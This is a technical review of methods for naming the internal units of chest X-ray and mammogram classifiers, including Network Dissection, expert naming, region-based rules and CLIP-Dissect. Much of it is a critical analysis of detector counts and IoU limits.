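Small lesions are hard for units to match because the final maps are coarse. One cell of a 7-by-7 map covers 1,024 pixels of the film, while a nodule about a centimetre across fits in a box of roughly 6 by 6 pixels. Even if a unit marks exactly the right cell on every film with such a nodule and nothing else, its IoU is 36/1,024, or 0.035, which is too low to pass. Interpolation can shrink the marked area and raise the score enough to pass, or spread the area and lower the score. Network Dissection works on any convolutional layer, and the earlier maps of a DenseNet-121 have 14 by 14 cells or more. But units in those maps have fewer layers before them, and in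 the scene networks such units tended to match simpler concepts.

Boxes cause a different problem, because diseased tissue is rarely rectangular. A pneumothorax often forms a thin crescent, and a box around it also contains a lot of lung. If the crescent fills a fifth of the box, a unit that marks the crescent perfectly scores no more than 0.2. A unit that responds to the ribs near the top of the lung, where air usually collects in an upright patient, may score as well or better. Pixel-level outlines would remove much of this ambiguity. Stanford AIMI provides them for 234 validation and 668 test films in CheXlocalize, the saliency benchmark from the last section, but Khakzar and colleagues did not use them.

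Finally, a unit can match only a concept that somebody has outlined. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for Broden, which has 1,197 entries. The chest vocabulary has only 22, two of them duplicates and one empty. Neither chest set has outlines for ribs, the diaphragm, pacemakers or side markers. A unit that responds to one of these may have a clear meaning but get no name, or get the name of something that overlaps with it. For example, a diaphragm unit might be labelled an effusion detector, since effusions collect just above the diaphragm.

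The shortage of outlines is easier to fix for anatomy. *CheXmask* (2023) supplies anatomical outlines for five large chest X-ray databases, but a model drew them, so its mistakes could lead to wrong names for units.

### A ceiling on the score

Another cause of the low scores follows from the definitions alone, by arithmetic that is not a published result. Suppose the annotation set has $N$ images of $P$ pixels each. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short paper on the method, describes the threshold as selecting 0.5% of the pixels over the entire dataset, so a unit marks $0.005\,NP$ pixels. If a concept occurs in a share $q$ of the images and fills, on average, a share $p$ of each image that has it, its outlines cover $pq\,NP$ pixels.

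The intersection cannot be larger than the area the unit marks, and the union cannot be smaller than the area of the outlines. When $pq$ is above 0.005, this gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} \le \frac{0.005\,NP}{pq\,NP} = \frac{0.005}{pq}$$

The bound holds under both studies' rules, because both sum over all the images that contain the concept. In the worked example, no unit could have scored above 49/240, or about 0.20, on consolidation. A concept with $pq$ above 0.125 cannot reach 0.04.

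The next table applies the bound to the COVID-19 set alone. The values of $q$ come from the film counts above, and the values of $p$ are guesses for illustration.

| Concept | $p$ | $q$ | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lung | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Ground-glass opacity | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| Consolidation | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Endotracheal tube | 0.01 | 0.13 | No limit below 1 |

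With these values, a unit that responds only to the right lung would fail the test because it cannot mark enough pixels. The limit is approximate because interpolation can enlarge or shrink the marked area.

Yet Khakzar and colleagues report detectors for the left lung and the cardiomediastinum. The outlines may fill less of the film than the table assumes, or interpolation may have enlarged the masks. The thresholds may also have been computed from both annotation sets together. The paper sets each threshold over "all images in the dataset", which could mean either set or both.

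With the two sets combined, the 100 COVID-19 films are about 9% of 1,083, and the IoU ceiling for a lung that fills 15% of the film rises from 0.033 to 0.36. But combining the sets also makes it easier for a unit to pass by accident. For example, a unit might respond only to some general quality of the COVID-19 films, such as their contrast, and mark random places on them. All of its marked pixels would fall on those films, so it would cover about 5.4% of each. Its IoU with the lung would then be about 0.041, which is enough for the name "right lung". With thresholds set on the COVID-19 films alone, random marks would score about 0.005.

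Marking more pixels would also raise the ceiling. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) revised the method, and its script *dissect_all.sh* keeps the top 1% of activations with the same bar of 0.04. This doubles the ceiling to $0.01/(pq)$, so a unit could pass the bar for a lung that fills 15% of every film.

The ceiling depends on the outlines and not on the network, so it is the same for any two models tested on the same films with the same threshold rule. Khakzar and colleagues are mainly interested in comparing models, and write that the number of detectors matters for this purpose. Comparing concepts within one model is riskier. A model may have 30 consolidation detectors and two lung detectors because consolidation fills less of the annotation set.

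## Which findings do the units of chest X-ray models detect?

The most direct evidence comes from DenseNet-121 networks that Khakzar and colleagues dissected in a paper for MICCAI 2021, a medical imaging conference. The networks differed in their training labels, their initial weights and how the training loss handled rare cases.

| Training labels | What the network has to predict | Do the labels name findings? |
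|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 14 observations, including consolidation, pneumonia and cardiomegaly | Yes |
| BrixIA | How badly COVID-19 has affected the lungs | No |
| Healthy or unhealthy | Whether the film shows any abnormality | No |

A CheXpert network may have a unit that detects consolidation only because consolidation was one of its training labels. Finding such a unit in a network trained only on the other labels suggests that the network learned to detect consolidation without a label for it.

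### CheXpert classifiers with plain and weighted loss

CheXpert's findings differ greatly in frequency. In the training set of Irvin and colleagues, 40.3% of studies are positive for pleural effusion, 6.8% for consolidation and 2.4% for pneumonia. Khakzar and colleagues give the last two prevalences as "0.066%" and "0.027%". These numbers make sense as proportions, meaning 6.6% and 2.7%, but can't be right as percentages, because 0.027% of the 187,641 studies would be about 51 with pneumonia, and Irvin and colleagues list 4,576. Khakzar and colleagues probably didn't count uncertain labels as positive, since that would have raised the figures to about 20% and 11%.

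Rare findings have little influence on what a network's units learn. For one film, the penalty from the first section changes with the total $z_c$ at a rate of $p_c - y_c$. Early in training, a network that can't yet tell films apart does best by giving every film the same probability, the finding's prevalence $\pi$. A positive film then pulls on the weights with a strength of $1-\pi$ and a negative film with a strength of $\pi$. The average over all films is

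$$\pi(1-\pi) + (1-\pi)\pi = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

A class-weighted loss penalizes errors on rare labels more heavily. One common scheme multiplies the penalty on positive films by $1/(2\pi)$ and the penalty on negative films by $1/(2(1-\pi))$. The best constant guess and the average pull are then both 0.5 for every finding. The figures below are calculated from the CheXpert prevalences, with uncertain labels counted as negative.

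| Finding | Prevalence | Average pull, plain loss | Average pull, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Under the unweighted loss, effusion influences the shared layers about ten times as much as pneumonia does, so a unit that helps only with pneumonia is unlikely to form.

The experiment fits this account. Khakzar and colleagues counted 65 concept detectors in the network trained with the plain loss and 100 in the one trained with the weighted loss. The weighted network had pneumonia detectors, which the plain one lacked, and three times as many consolidation detectors. But it was no more accurate by AUC or by F1, which combines the share of true cases a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

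The lack of any gain in accuracy is not very surprising, because for an ideal classifier the weighting above only adds a constant, $\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, to each finding's total (about 3.7 for pneumonia). Every film's total rises by the same amount, so the films stay in the same order and the AUC does not change. The best achievable F1 doesn't change either, provided the cut-off for a positive call moves with the totals. Real networks aren't ideal, but weighting can change their units without improving how they rank films. The plain network may have held the same information about consolidation in mixtures of units that match no outline.

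The weighted network is no more accurate than the other, but it has 50% more detectors, which is a reason to prefer it for inspecting the units. Batch normalisation similarly made accuracy and the number of detectors diverge in Bau and colleagues' scene networks.

The split between pneumonia and consolidation is less certain than the total. Irvin and colleagues note that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, and they included it as a label for films that suggested infection. On a film, pneumonia often appears as consolidation. The annotations also come from different sets, with NIH boxes for pneumonia and General Blockchain outlines for consolidation. A unit that responds to any dense white patch in the lung could therefore get either name, depending on small differences in overlap. Weighting probably did produce more units for such patches, but it is harder to tell how many of them are specific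 to pneumonia.

### Models trained on severity scores

The BrixIA networks learned to predict numbers that summarise how much of the lung is abnormal. None of the labels contains the word "consolidation", but Khakzar and colleagues found units that matched findings. This is their clearest example of units learning to detect findings that were not labelled.

The scores do carry information about the findings, though. Radiologists give a zone a 3 when changes in the air sacs dominate, so a 3 is close to a consolidation label for that zone. Distinguishing haze from solid white patches would therefore help a network predict the scores.

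Khakzar and colleagues trained these models on either the six zone scores or the global score, starting from either CheXpert or ImageNet weights, with and without loss weighting. They present the results as charts, and the only totals they give in the text are the 65 and 100 from the CheXpert comparison. Some conditions are also more informative than others about where findings come from.

Zone scores give the network far more detail than a global score. A global score of 6 could come from a mild abnormality in all six zones (1+1+1+1+1+1) or from severe disease in two of them (3+3+0+0+0+0), and 336 combinations of zone scores add up to 6. A network trained on the global score gets the same label for all of them and has to learn without zone labels which parts of the film account for the score.

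Separate evidence makes it more plausible that a network can learn about local disease from a single number per film. In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the global score alone, then used a saliency method to find the regions sharing the most information with the network's output. They concluded that the model had implicitly learned how severe the disease was in different regions. That result concerns location, so it can't show whether any unit separates consolidation from ground-glass opacity.

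The starting weights matter even more for the claim that findings emerge from severity scores. CheXpert has labels for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis, so a network trained on it first may already have detectors for these findings before it trains on BrixIA. Training on severity scores would then only have to preserve them. ImageNet has no such labels, so a consolidation detector is much better evidence of emergence in a network that went straight from ImageNet to BrixIA than in one that started from CheXpert.

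What neurons detect also depends on earlier training data in mammogram models. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) scores the similarity between neurons and written concepts, and compares a model trained on mammograms with one trained on other data. The mammography model's neurons aligned more strongly and more stably with concepts relevant to mammography, and the categories that recurred in it were findings and their interpretation. If the same is true of chest X-rays, pretraining on CheXpert should make units for chest findings more likely, but those units would be partly due to CheXpert's labels.

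The outlined COVID-19 films allow a stricter test of the severity models. They come from a public collection started by Joseph Paul Cohen, and *Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of Lung Pneumonia* (2023) describes 192 films from Cohen's COVID-19 data that two radiologists scored on the Brixia scale. For any films in both sets, researchers could check whether a unit named "consolidation" responds more strongly in zones with a score of 3 than in zones with a score of 1. If it responds equally to both, it probably detects any opacity.

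### Models trained on healthy and unhealthy films

A healthy/unhealthy label gives a network even less information about specific findings, because it combines every abnormality into one category. A film with a small effusion and a film with a collapsed lung have the same label. A network can predict this label well by detecting the separate findings or by detecting general signs of illness that many findings share.

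The network that Khakzar and colleagues trained on these labels without weighting learned mostly detectors of heart size. Detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis appeared when they added weighting.

Heart size is an easy cue for a network of this kind. The heart fills a large part of the image, so a unit that responds to it has a high mean after global average pooling, whereas a small opacity adds little to a unit's mean. Enlarged hearts are also common among hospital patients and often accompany other disease.

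The annotation procedure also favours heart detectors. Suppose the box around an enlarged heart fills 15% of the film. If all the pixels a unit marks on such films fall inside the box, its IoU is the marked share of the film divided by 0.15. The unit then reaches the threshold of 0.04 by marking 0.6% of each film with cardiomegaly, only slightly more than the 0.5% that every unit marks on average. The heart lies in nearly the same place on every film, so a unit could pass by responding to any large pale shape in the middle of the chest, without measuring the size of the heart.

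It is harder to explain why weighting brought out the lung findings. In a CheXpert classifier, the weighted loss raises the influence of pneumonia directly because pneumonia has its own output, but a healthy/unhealthy classifier has only one distinction to weight. The reason may be that healthy films are rare, as they are in CheXpert. Irvin and colleagues' software assigns "no finding" only when it classifies no pathology as positive or uncertain, and 8.9% of the studies qualify. With labels that uneven, a network that called every film unhealthy would be right 91% of the time. Weighting increases the penalty for calling a healthy film unhealthy. To recognise a healthy film, the network has to rule out abnormalities throughout the chest, in the lungs as well as the heart. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, weighting should matter less where healthy and unhealthy films are about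 equally common.

The lung detectors are comparable to the object detectors in Bau and colleagues' scene networks. Consolidation helps make a chest film unhealthy, much as a bed helps make a room a bedroom. The chest result also shows that training on a coarse label can easily produce something other than such detectors. Both networks were trained on the same two categories, but only the weighted one developed detectors for a range of lung findings.

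### How the detectors changed during training

Khakzar and colleagues also applied the procedure at different points in training. The mix of detector types shifted between epochs (passes through the training films), so the concepts a network appears to have learned depend partly on when its training stopped. The total number of detectors can stay the same despite such a shift, for example if ten units stop matching the heart and ten others start matching consolidation.

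Some detectors were present before training on chest films began. Units learned from everyday photographs respond to edges, textures and large bright shapes, which also occur on radiographs. The heart calculation above shows how such a unit could pass without having learned anything about disease. Concepts outlined on only one or two films, such as pneumothorax in the COVID-19 set, can also produce matches by chance.

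The final counts therefore overstate how many detectors the training labels produced. A fairer measure would subtract the units that already passed before training. If, for illustration, 30 units had passed before either CheXpert network began training, the plain network would have gained 35 detectors and the weighted one 70. Weighting would then have doubled the gain, while raising the total by only about half.

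Weighting also changes how fast a network learns each finding, so two networks can reach the same stage of training at different epochs. Counting the detectors in both networks at several epochs would show whether the weighted one ends up with more detectors or only develops them sooner.

### How firm the counts are

The difference between 65 and 100 is large enough to take seriously, but only repeated training runs can show how much the count varies, and Khakzar and colleagues mention none. If the counts cover the 1,024 final units of a DenseNet-121, they are about 6% and 10% of the total. The difference would be nearly three standard errors if each unit passed or failed independently. However, the units of one network train together, so a different random start could change many of them at once.

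Irvin and colleagues trained each of their CheXpert models three times and combined 30 saved versions of the network before comparing ways of handling uncertain labels. Researchers cannot combine individual units across runs this way, because unit 12 in one network need not correspond to unit 12 in another, but they could easily average the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors when they trained a scene network from three different starting points, which is mildly reassuring about the total. It is weak evidence about small categories such as pneumonia, where a difference of a few units can determine whether a network has any detectors at all.

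The small categories are also the most sensitive to the threshold. If several units have an IoU near 0.04, a slight change in overlap can make a whole category appear or disappear. Bau and colleagues reported stable rankings by total, which doesn't show that the counts in small categories are stable. Supporting a claim that weighting created pneumonia detectors requires the underlying IoUs, or at least the same count at several thresholds.

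The short list of concepts also makes the comparison between networks incomplete. Weighting might have replaced units that detect unlisted structures with units that detect listed findings, which would have raised the count without increasing the number of interpretable units.

These problems don't make it likely that the detectors in the severity and healthy/unhealthy models are all accidental, since detecting abnormal lung helps such networks predict their labels. The evidence is good enough to conclude that a chest network can develop units for findings it has no labels for, but too limited to establish how many such units a given kind of training produces or to rank the BrixIA training conditions with confidence.

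### Later work

No replication of these counts on chest films appears to have been published by October 2026, although Khakzar and colleagues released their code and the datasets are public. Later studies have examined other organs or other concepts, or used other ways of reading a layer.

*Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis* (2022), which shares authors with the chest study, extended Network Dissection to three-dimensional images of the spine. It selected the ten of its network's 512 units whose activity correlated most strongly with correctly detected fractures. Clinical experts looked at 25 strongly activating fracture cases for each unit. They could connect seven of the ten units to a clinical explanation and saw no immediate association for the other three. This share isn't comparable with the much lower one in the chest networks, because the spine study chose units that already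 tracked the diagnosis and let experts describe what they saw instead of requiring a match with an outline.

The closest work on chest films is *From explanation to intervention*, which studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network. It used a separate model to locate nine anatomical regions on each film, and compared those regions with the areas where each unit was active. The resulting names refer to places in the chest, so a unit that responds to fluid at the base of the lung could get the same name as one that responds to the normal lung base. The study therefore doesn't show how many units detect effusion or consolidation.

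Other recent studies no longer try to name single units. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a chest X-ray classifier to rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, instead describes concept directions, which are weighted combinations of units. It reports that the directions for scoliosis, over-inflated lungs and endotracheal tubes each separated held-out films with an AUC above 0.96. The model's developers made these measurements themselves, and a good direction for a finding does not imply that any single unit detects it.

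## Can units be named without outlined findings?

Network Dissection depends on outlines, but the outlined chest X-rays cover few findings. Other methods replace the outlines with a person's judgement, software that locates parts of the anatomy, or a model trained to match words with images.

### Looking at the images that activate a unit

The oldest method needs no labels. Researchers run a collection of images through the network, record how strongly each one activates a unit, and look at the images that activate it most, usually with the active area highlighted. If most of these images show a white patch at the base of a lung, "basal opacity" is a reasonable first name for the unit.

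The images that activate a unit most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample. A unit whose ten strongest responses are all to large effusions may also respond weakly to the diaphragm on thousands of other films, and those weak responses still count in the mean that the classifier uses.

*Feature visualisation* produces an artificial image instead. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation and changes the pixels slightly to increase it. In principle, the resulting image shows what drives the unit without the things that merely accompany it in real images, but people often struggle to interpret these pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt even the clear ones.

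Feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to show what a unit detects, can be completely wrong. In one experiment, researchers added a small circuit to the last layer of Inception-V1, a network trained on everyday photographs. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image, which is easy because the synthesis starts from noise. It then passes on the output of a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photograph, or of one that responds to doughnuts if it is synthesised. Feature visualisation therefore produces a doughnut for a unit that, in photographs, responds only to feathers. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

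Nobody is likely to sabotage a research model this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary Inception-V1. If a synthesised image of a cat shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured this in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

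Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a reader knows which images produce the lowest and highest values. If the reader always guesses 5 for a new image, the guess will never be off by more than 5. They proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller maximum error, because many functions have the same extremes but differ everywhere in between.

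The experiments used photographs, so they don't measure how misleading synthesised radiographs would be, but the proof does not depend on the kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside real images. Choosing real images from the whole range of activations would also address the mathematical objection better than using only the ten images with the highest activations.

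### Radiologists as the source of names

The first detailed attempts to have medical experts name units used mammograms. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four convolutional networks to predict whether a patch of a mammogram contained cancer. They showed two breast radiologists and a medical physicist the patches that most strongly activated selected units, along with the whole mammogram. The experts said whether they recognised a distinct pattern, described it, and judged how it related to breast cancer.

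Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammogram reports. The only training labels were "cancer" and "no cancer", but readers recognised units for calcifications, large benign masses and spiculation (lines radiating from a mass). Some units had no apparent connection with cancer, and others mixed masses with calcifications. Because the comparison was qualitative and the readers were among the paper's authors, the comparison shows that such units exist but not how common they are.

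In a follow-up study, the researchers chose units by their influence on the network's predictions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, trained a ResNet-152 to classify patches as normal, benign or malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many to show to experts. For each image and class $c$, they scored the influence of unit $k$ as

$$w_{c,k}\,\max_{i,j} f_k(i,j)$$

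and selected the 20 units that were most often influential for each class. The 60 selected units filled 59% of the places in the per-image top eight for the normal class, 70% for benign and 76% for malignant. At least one of two experts, a radiologist and a medical physicist, could name a medical pattern for 45 of the 60. The names were often more specific than any label in training, such as "benign vascular calcifications" and "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins".

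The influence score uses the maximum of the feature map, while the network uses its mean. A unit with one very active cell can therefore outrank a unit that is moderately active everywhere and adds more to the output. Only one expert had to recognize each of the 45 names, so the count doesn't show how often two experts would choose the same name.

DeepMiner attaches these names to individual predictions. On one mammogram, the network called a benign mass malignant, and the most influential unit was one an expert had named "calcified vessels", a benign finding. The name shows that something is wrong, whereas a heat map would have shown only the location. But the name doesn't show whether the network had learned a bad association or the unit also responds to something more suspicious than vessels.

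Wu and colleagues compared the names with the radiologists' independent descriptions of the same mammograms, scoring how similar the words were in meaning. The score averaged 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. These figures are hard to interpret without the score for names paired with the wrong mammograms, since almost any two phrases about breast lesions have related words.

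### Matching units with parts of the chest

*From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete attempt to name units on chest films without outlined findings. It names units by anatomical region, builds rules from those units, and lets a medical expert edit the rules.

Ngan and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to distinguish films showing pleural effusion from healthy ones. They used 400 CheXpert films for training and 80 for validation, with equal numbers of each kind, after removing films with artifacts or with devices that hid much of the chest. They trained the network with elite backpropagation, a method that ties each class to a small number of units that activate rarely but strongly. The network's units may therefore be easier to interpret than those of an ordinary classifier.

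The nine regions, which a separate network located on each film, were the windpipe, the upper mediastinum (the upper part of the space between the lungs), the heart, both collarbones, both hila (where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs) and both costophrenic angles (the sharp corners between ribs and diaphragm). For each of the 512 units, the procedure was:

1. Compare the unit's active area on every film with each of the nine regions.
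2. Count a hit when the IoU is above 0.5.
3. Name the unit after the region with the most hits, provided that it has hits on more than 70% of the films.
4. Leave the unit unnamed if it hits more than two regions this often.

The IoU threshold is far above Network Dissection's 0.04, but the task is also easier because the heart is large and appears in nearly the same place on every film, while a consolidation can be small, absent or almost anywhere in the lungs. About 97 of the 512 units (19%) passed.

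### From named units to rules

Ngan and colleagues then used a method called ERIC to turn the units into true-or-false statements. For unit $k$ on film $n$, ERIC adds up the absolute values in the feature map and compares the total with its average over the $N$ training films:

$$a_k(n) = \sum_{i,j} |f_k^{(n)}(i,j)|, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_k(n)$$

The statement for unit $k$ is true if $a_k(n) > \theta_k$ and false otherwise. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from these statements. Each path through the tree is a rule, and three statements per rule were enough to approximate the network well.

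The first tree used five units, each identified by a two-letter code. ET matched the upper mediastinum, QN matched the heart, EV and OT both matched the right collarbone, and PA matched no region. An experienced medical professional saw no meaningful link between effusion and PA, EV or OT. New rules that excluded those three units used ET, QN and two units for the hila, QT (left) and AE (right).

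| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| First rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules after the expert's changes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of effusion films that a model labels as effusion, and specificity is the share of healthy films it labels as healthy. Fidelity is the share of films to which the rules and the network give the same label.

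These percentages probably come from the training films. Each training class has 200 films, and 186 of 200 gives the sensitivity of 93.0%. The validation set has 40 effusion films, and no whole number of them gives that figure. If the percentages do come from the training films, the rise in specificity is one film, and the fall in fidelity is about five more films on which the rules and the network disagree.

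That fall matters more than its size suggests, because the expert changed only the rules. The network still contains the collarbone units and uses them as it did before. If the rules are meant to explain the network, replacing a strange but informative unit with a sensible one can make the explanation more reassuring but less accurate. The change does improve clinical relevance if the rules are meant to replace the network and they work on new films.

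Four of the revised rules show how the tree reaches an answer:

| ET (upper mediastinum) | QN (heart) | QT (left hilum) | AE (right hilum) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Not used | Not used | Healthy |
| False | Not used | False | Not used | Effusion |
| False | Not used | True | False | Effusion |
| False | Not used | True | True | Healthy |

On one validation film with an effusion, whiteness obscures the upper mediastinum. ET's total is below its average, so its statement is false, and the tree next checks the left hilum. The airways and vessels there are hard to see, and QT's statement is false too. The second rule then gives "effusion", which is correct. QN and AE also indicate effusion, but the rule doesn't use them.

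On another validation film with an effusion, the fork of the windpipe and the edge of the heart are both clear. ET is true and QN is false, so the first rule wrongly classifies the film as healthy. A radiologist could easily follow the tree's mistake and say what it missed. Grad-CAM, by comparison, highlighted the mediastinum on the example films whether the prediction was healthy or effusion.

### Whether a region name is enough

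The name "heart" identifies where QN is active, but not what makes it active. QN's total tends to be high when an effusion hides the edge of the heart and low when the edge is clear. A reader who knew only the region might well assume the opposite. ET's total, in contrast, is high when the structures of the upper mediastinum are easy to see.

Ngan and colleagues learned more about what the units detect by comparing the units' totals with standard measures of image texture. One of these is joint entropy, which is low when the brightness of neighbouring pixels is uniform and high when it varies unpredictably. The totals for QN and OD, another heart unit, rose as the joint entropy of the heart region fell, so a fuller name for QN would be "uniform whiteness around the heart". ET's total rose with the variation in brightness in the upper mediastinum.

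The correlations are only weak evidence for that name. Half of the films show an effusion and half are healthy, and effusions make several regions more uniform at once. Any unit that separates the two groups will correlate with any texture measure that also separates them, whether or not the unit responds to texture. Correlations within each group would be better evidence. Ngan and colleagues also found it hard to tell the effects of similar texture measures apart.

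Replacing QN with OD in the rules gave a sensitivity of 92.0%, a specificity of 97.0% and a fidelity of 96.8%. This supports the heart region as a source of information. It also means that good rules don't identify the one unit that the network relies on, since another unit can replace it with little loss in performance.

### The units without a region

Ngan and colleagues muted groups of units (set their outputs to zero) to find out how much the network depends on the named units.

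| Units left active | Share of all units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 96.2% |
| All units with a region | 19% | 94.3% |
| All units without a region | 81% | 93.0% |
| Random units without a region, in equal number to those with one | 19% | About 78% |
| Units for the heart, upper mediastinum and hila | At most 11% | 92.0% |

Units with a region are clearly more useful on average, since an equal number of units without one gives an accuracy of only about 78%. But all the units without a region together do nearly as well as all the units with one. Removing every nameable unit would lower the network's accuracy by only about three percentage points, so an explanation that uses only nameable units can be accurate and still leave out most of the evidence available to the network.

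Ngan and colleagues had earlier built a set of rules from units that almost never matched a region. The rules had a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 64.0%, and they suggested that such units might have learned nothing relevant and could be disregarded. The muting results contradict that suggestion, and Ngan and colleagues acknowledge that relevant information remains in these units. The results probably differ because each rule uses at most three units and reduces each to true or false, while the network adds up small contributions from hundreds of units.

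The units for the two costophrenic angles and the two collarbones together gave an accuracy of 54.8%, barely better than guessing. This is odd, because the fluid of an effusion collects in the angles when a patient is upright. The network may have relied on the heart and hila instead, since large effusions, and the heart failure that often causes them, change those regions too. Alternatively, the naming rule may have left units that detect fluid in the angles among the 81% without a region. The angles are small, and a unit on a coarse grid can easily mark an area twice their size, which makes an IoU above 0.5 impossible.

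### Names from models that link images and text

CLIP is a model trained on a very large number of images and their captions. It turns an image or a phrase into a vector, and the vectors of an image and a phrase are similar when the phrase describes the image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it to name units from unlabelled images and a list of candidate words:

1. CLIP computes a vector $I_n$ for each image and $T_m$ for each word. The product $P_{n,m} = I_n \cdot T_m$ measures how well word $m$ fits image $n$.
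2. The network under study processes the same images, and the mean of unit $k$'s feature map is recorded for each one.
3. The unit gets the word that best fits the images on which this mean is highest, compared with how well the word fits the top images of other units.

The comparison in the last step stops general words from winning every time. In its simplest form, the score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is

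$$s(t,k) = \log \prod_{n \in B_k} p(t \mid n) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of top images, $p(t \mid n)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $n$, $p(t)$ is the average of the product over all the units in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and a unit has two top films. A CLIP-like model gives "lung" a probability of 0.5 on each film and "effusion" 0.4, so the products are 0.25 and 0.16. If the averages over the layer are 0.20 for "lung" and 0.02 for "effusion", the scores are $\log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22$ and $\log(0.16/0.02) = 2.08$. "Effusion" wins because it fits this unit's films unusually well. The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down the ranking.

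Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on units with known answers. In the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each unit stands for one of 1,000 classes. With the class names as candidates, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of these units correctly using ImageNet photographs and 46% using CIFAR-100 photographs. It also named 58% of 267 last-layer units in a scene network correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Hidden units are harder, since nobody trained them to stand for a class. Oikarinen and Weng report that the names were a good match for 65.5% of 500 random hidden units on average.

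The method also correctly named some units that detect things none of its images showed. With CIFAR-100, which has no photographs of dogs, it gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed units. This helps when a collection has gaps, but it also means that a name doesn't guarantee that the finding appears on any of the films.

CLIP-Dissect has two limitations that matter for radiology. It works only on images that its image-text model can handle, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on highly specialised ones. It also ignores where in the image a unit is active. Effusion, collapsed lung and an enlarged heart often appear on the same film, so a unit that responds to the edge of the heart could be named "effusion" if the films that activate it most also show effusion. Outlines can separate the two because they record location.

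CLIP-Dissect always gives a unit its best-matching word, even if the unit has no clear meaning, so *From Colors to Classes* (2025) adds a minimum score below which units stay unnamed. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to those used for naming and includes a case study on skin lesions. MILAN, an earlier method, generates whole phrases instead of choosing from a list. It looks for a description that is much more likely given the image regions that activate the unit most strongly than it is in general (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, 2023). But MILAN was trained on human descriptions of units, so radiologists would need to write new ones for a radiology version.

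The closest medical adaptation is *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, which replaces CLIP with a model trained on mammograms and reports. Its 763 candidate concepts include 369 from mammography, compiled with two radiologists. For one unit, the five best concepts all contained the word "calcification", and the top five images all showed multiple calcifications.

Another example, unit 451, is weaker than it looks. Four of its five best concepts mentioned breast implants and four of its five top images showed them, but 42 of the 84 images in that test had implants. A unit that ranked the images at random would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time. In the main experiment on the mammography model, the network under study was also the image half of the model that supplied the names. If that half confuses two findings, its units and their names could contain the same mistake.

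As of October 2026, we could find no published study that uses CLIP-Dissect to name the units of a convolutional chest X-ray classifier. Such a study could use the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR. The closest work on chest imaging is by Tang and colleagues, who had a language model name sparse features computed from a classifier rather than the classifier's own units.

### Names from an ontology

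Concept induction requires information about what each image contains, but not where. It also uses an ontology, a structured collection of concepts and the relations between them (for example, a sink is a kind of plumbing fixture). In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied it to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. They studied 64 units in a layer after the convolutions, where each unit produces a single number per image instead of a feature map.

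For each unit, images with at least 80% of its maximum activation served as positives, and those with at most 20% as negatives. A program searched an ontology derived from Wikipedia for an expression that applies to the positives but not to the negatives. It scored each candidate by coverage, the share of these images that the expression classifies correctly. With 10 positives and 40 negatives, an expression that fits 8 positives and 4 negatives has a coverage of $(8+36)/50 = 0.88$. But an expression that fits no image has a coverage of $40/50 = 0.80$, so a high score means little when negatives are far more common than positives.

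Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore tested the names on new images. They searched Google Images for each name and checked whether the unit responded to the results. In the main check, 32 of the 64 units responded to at least 80% of their images. On a separate set of images, 29 of those 32 responded significantly more strongly to images for their own names than to images for other names.

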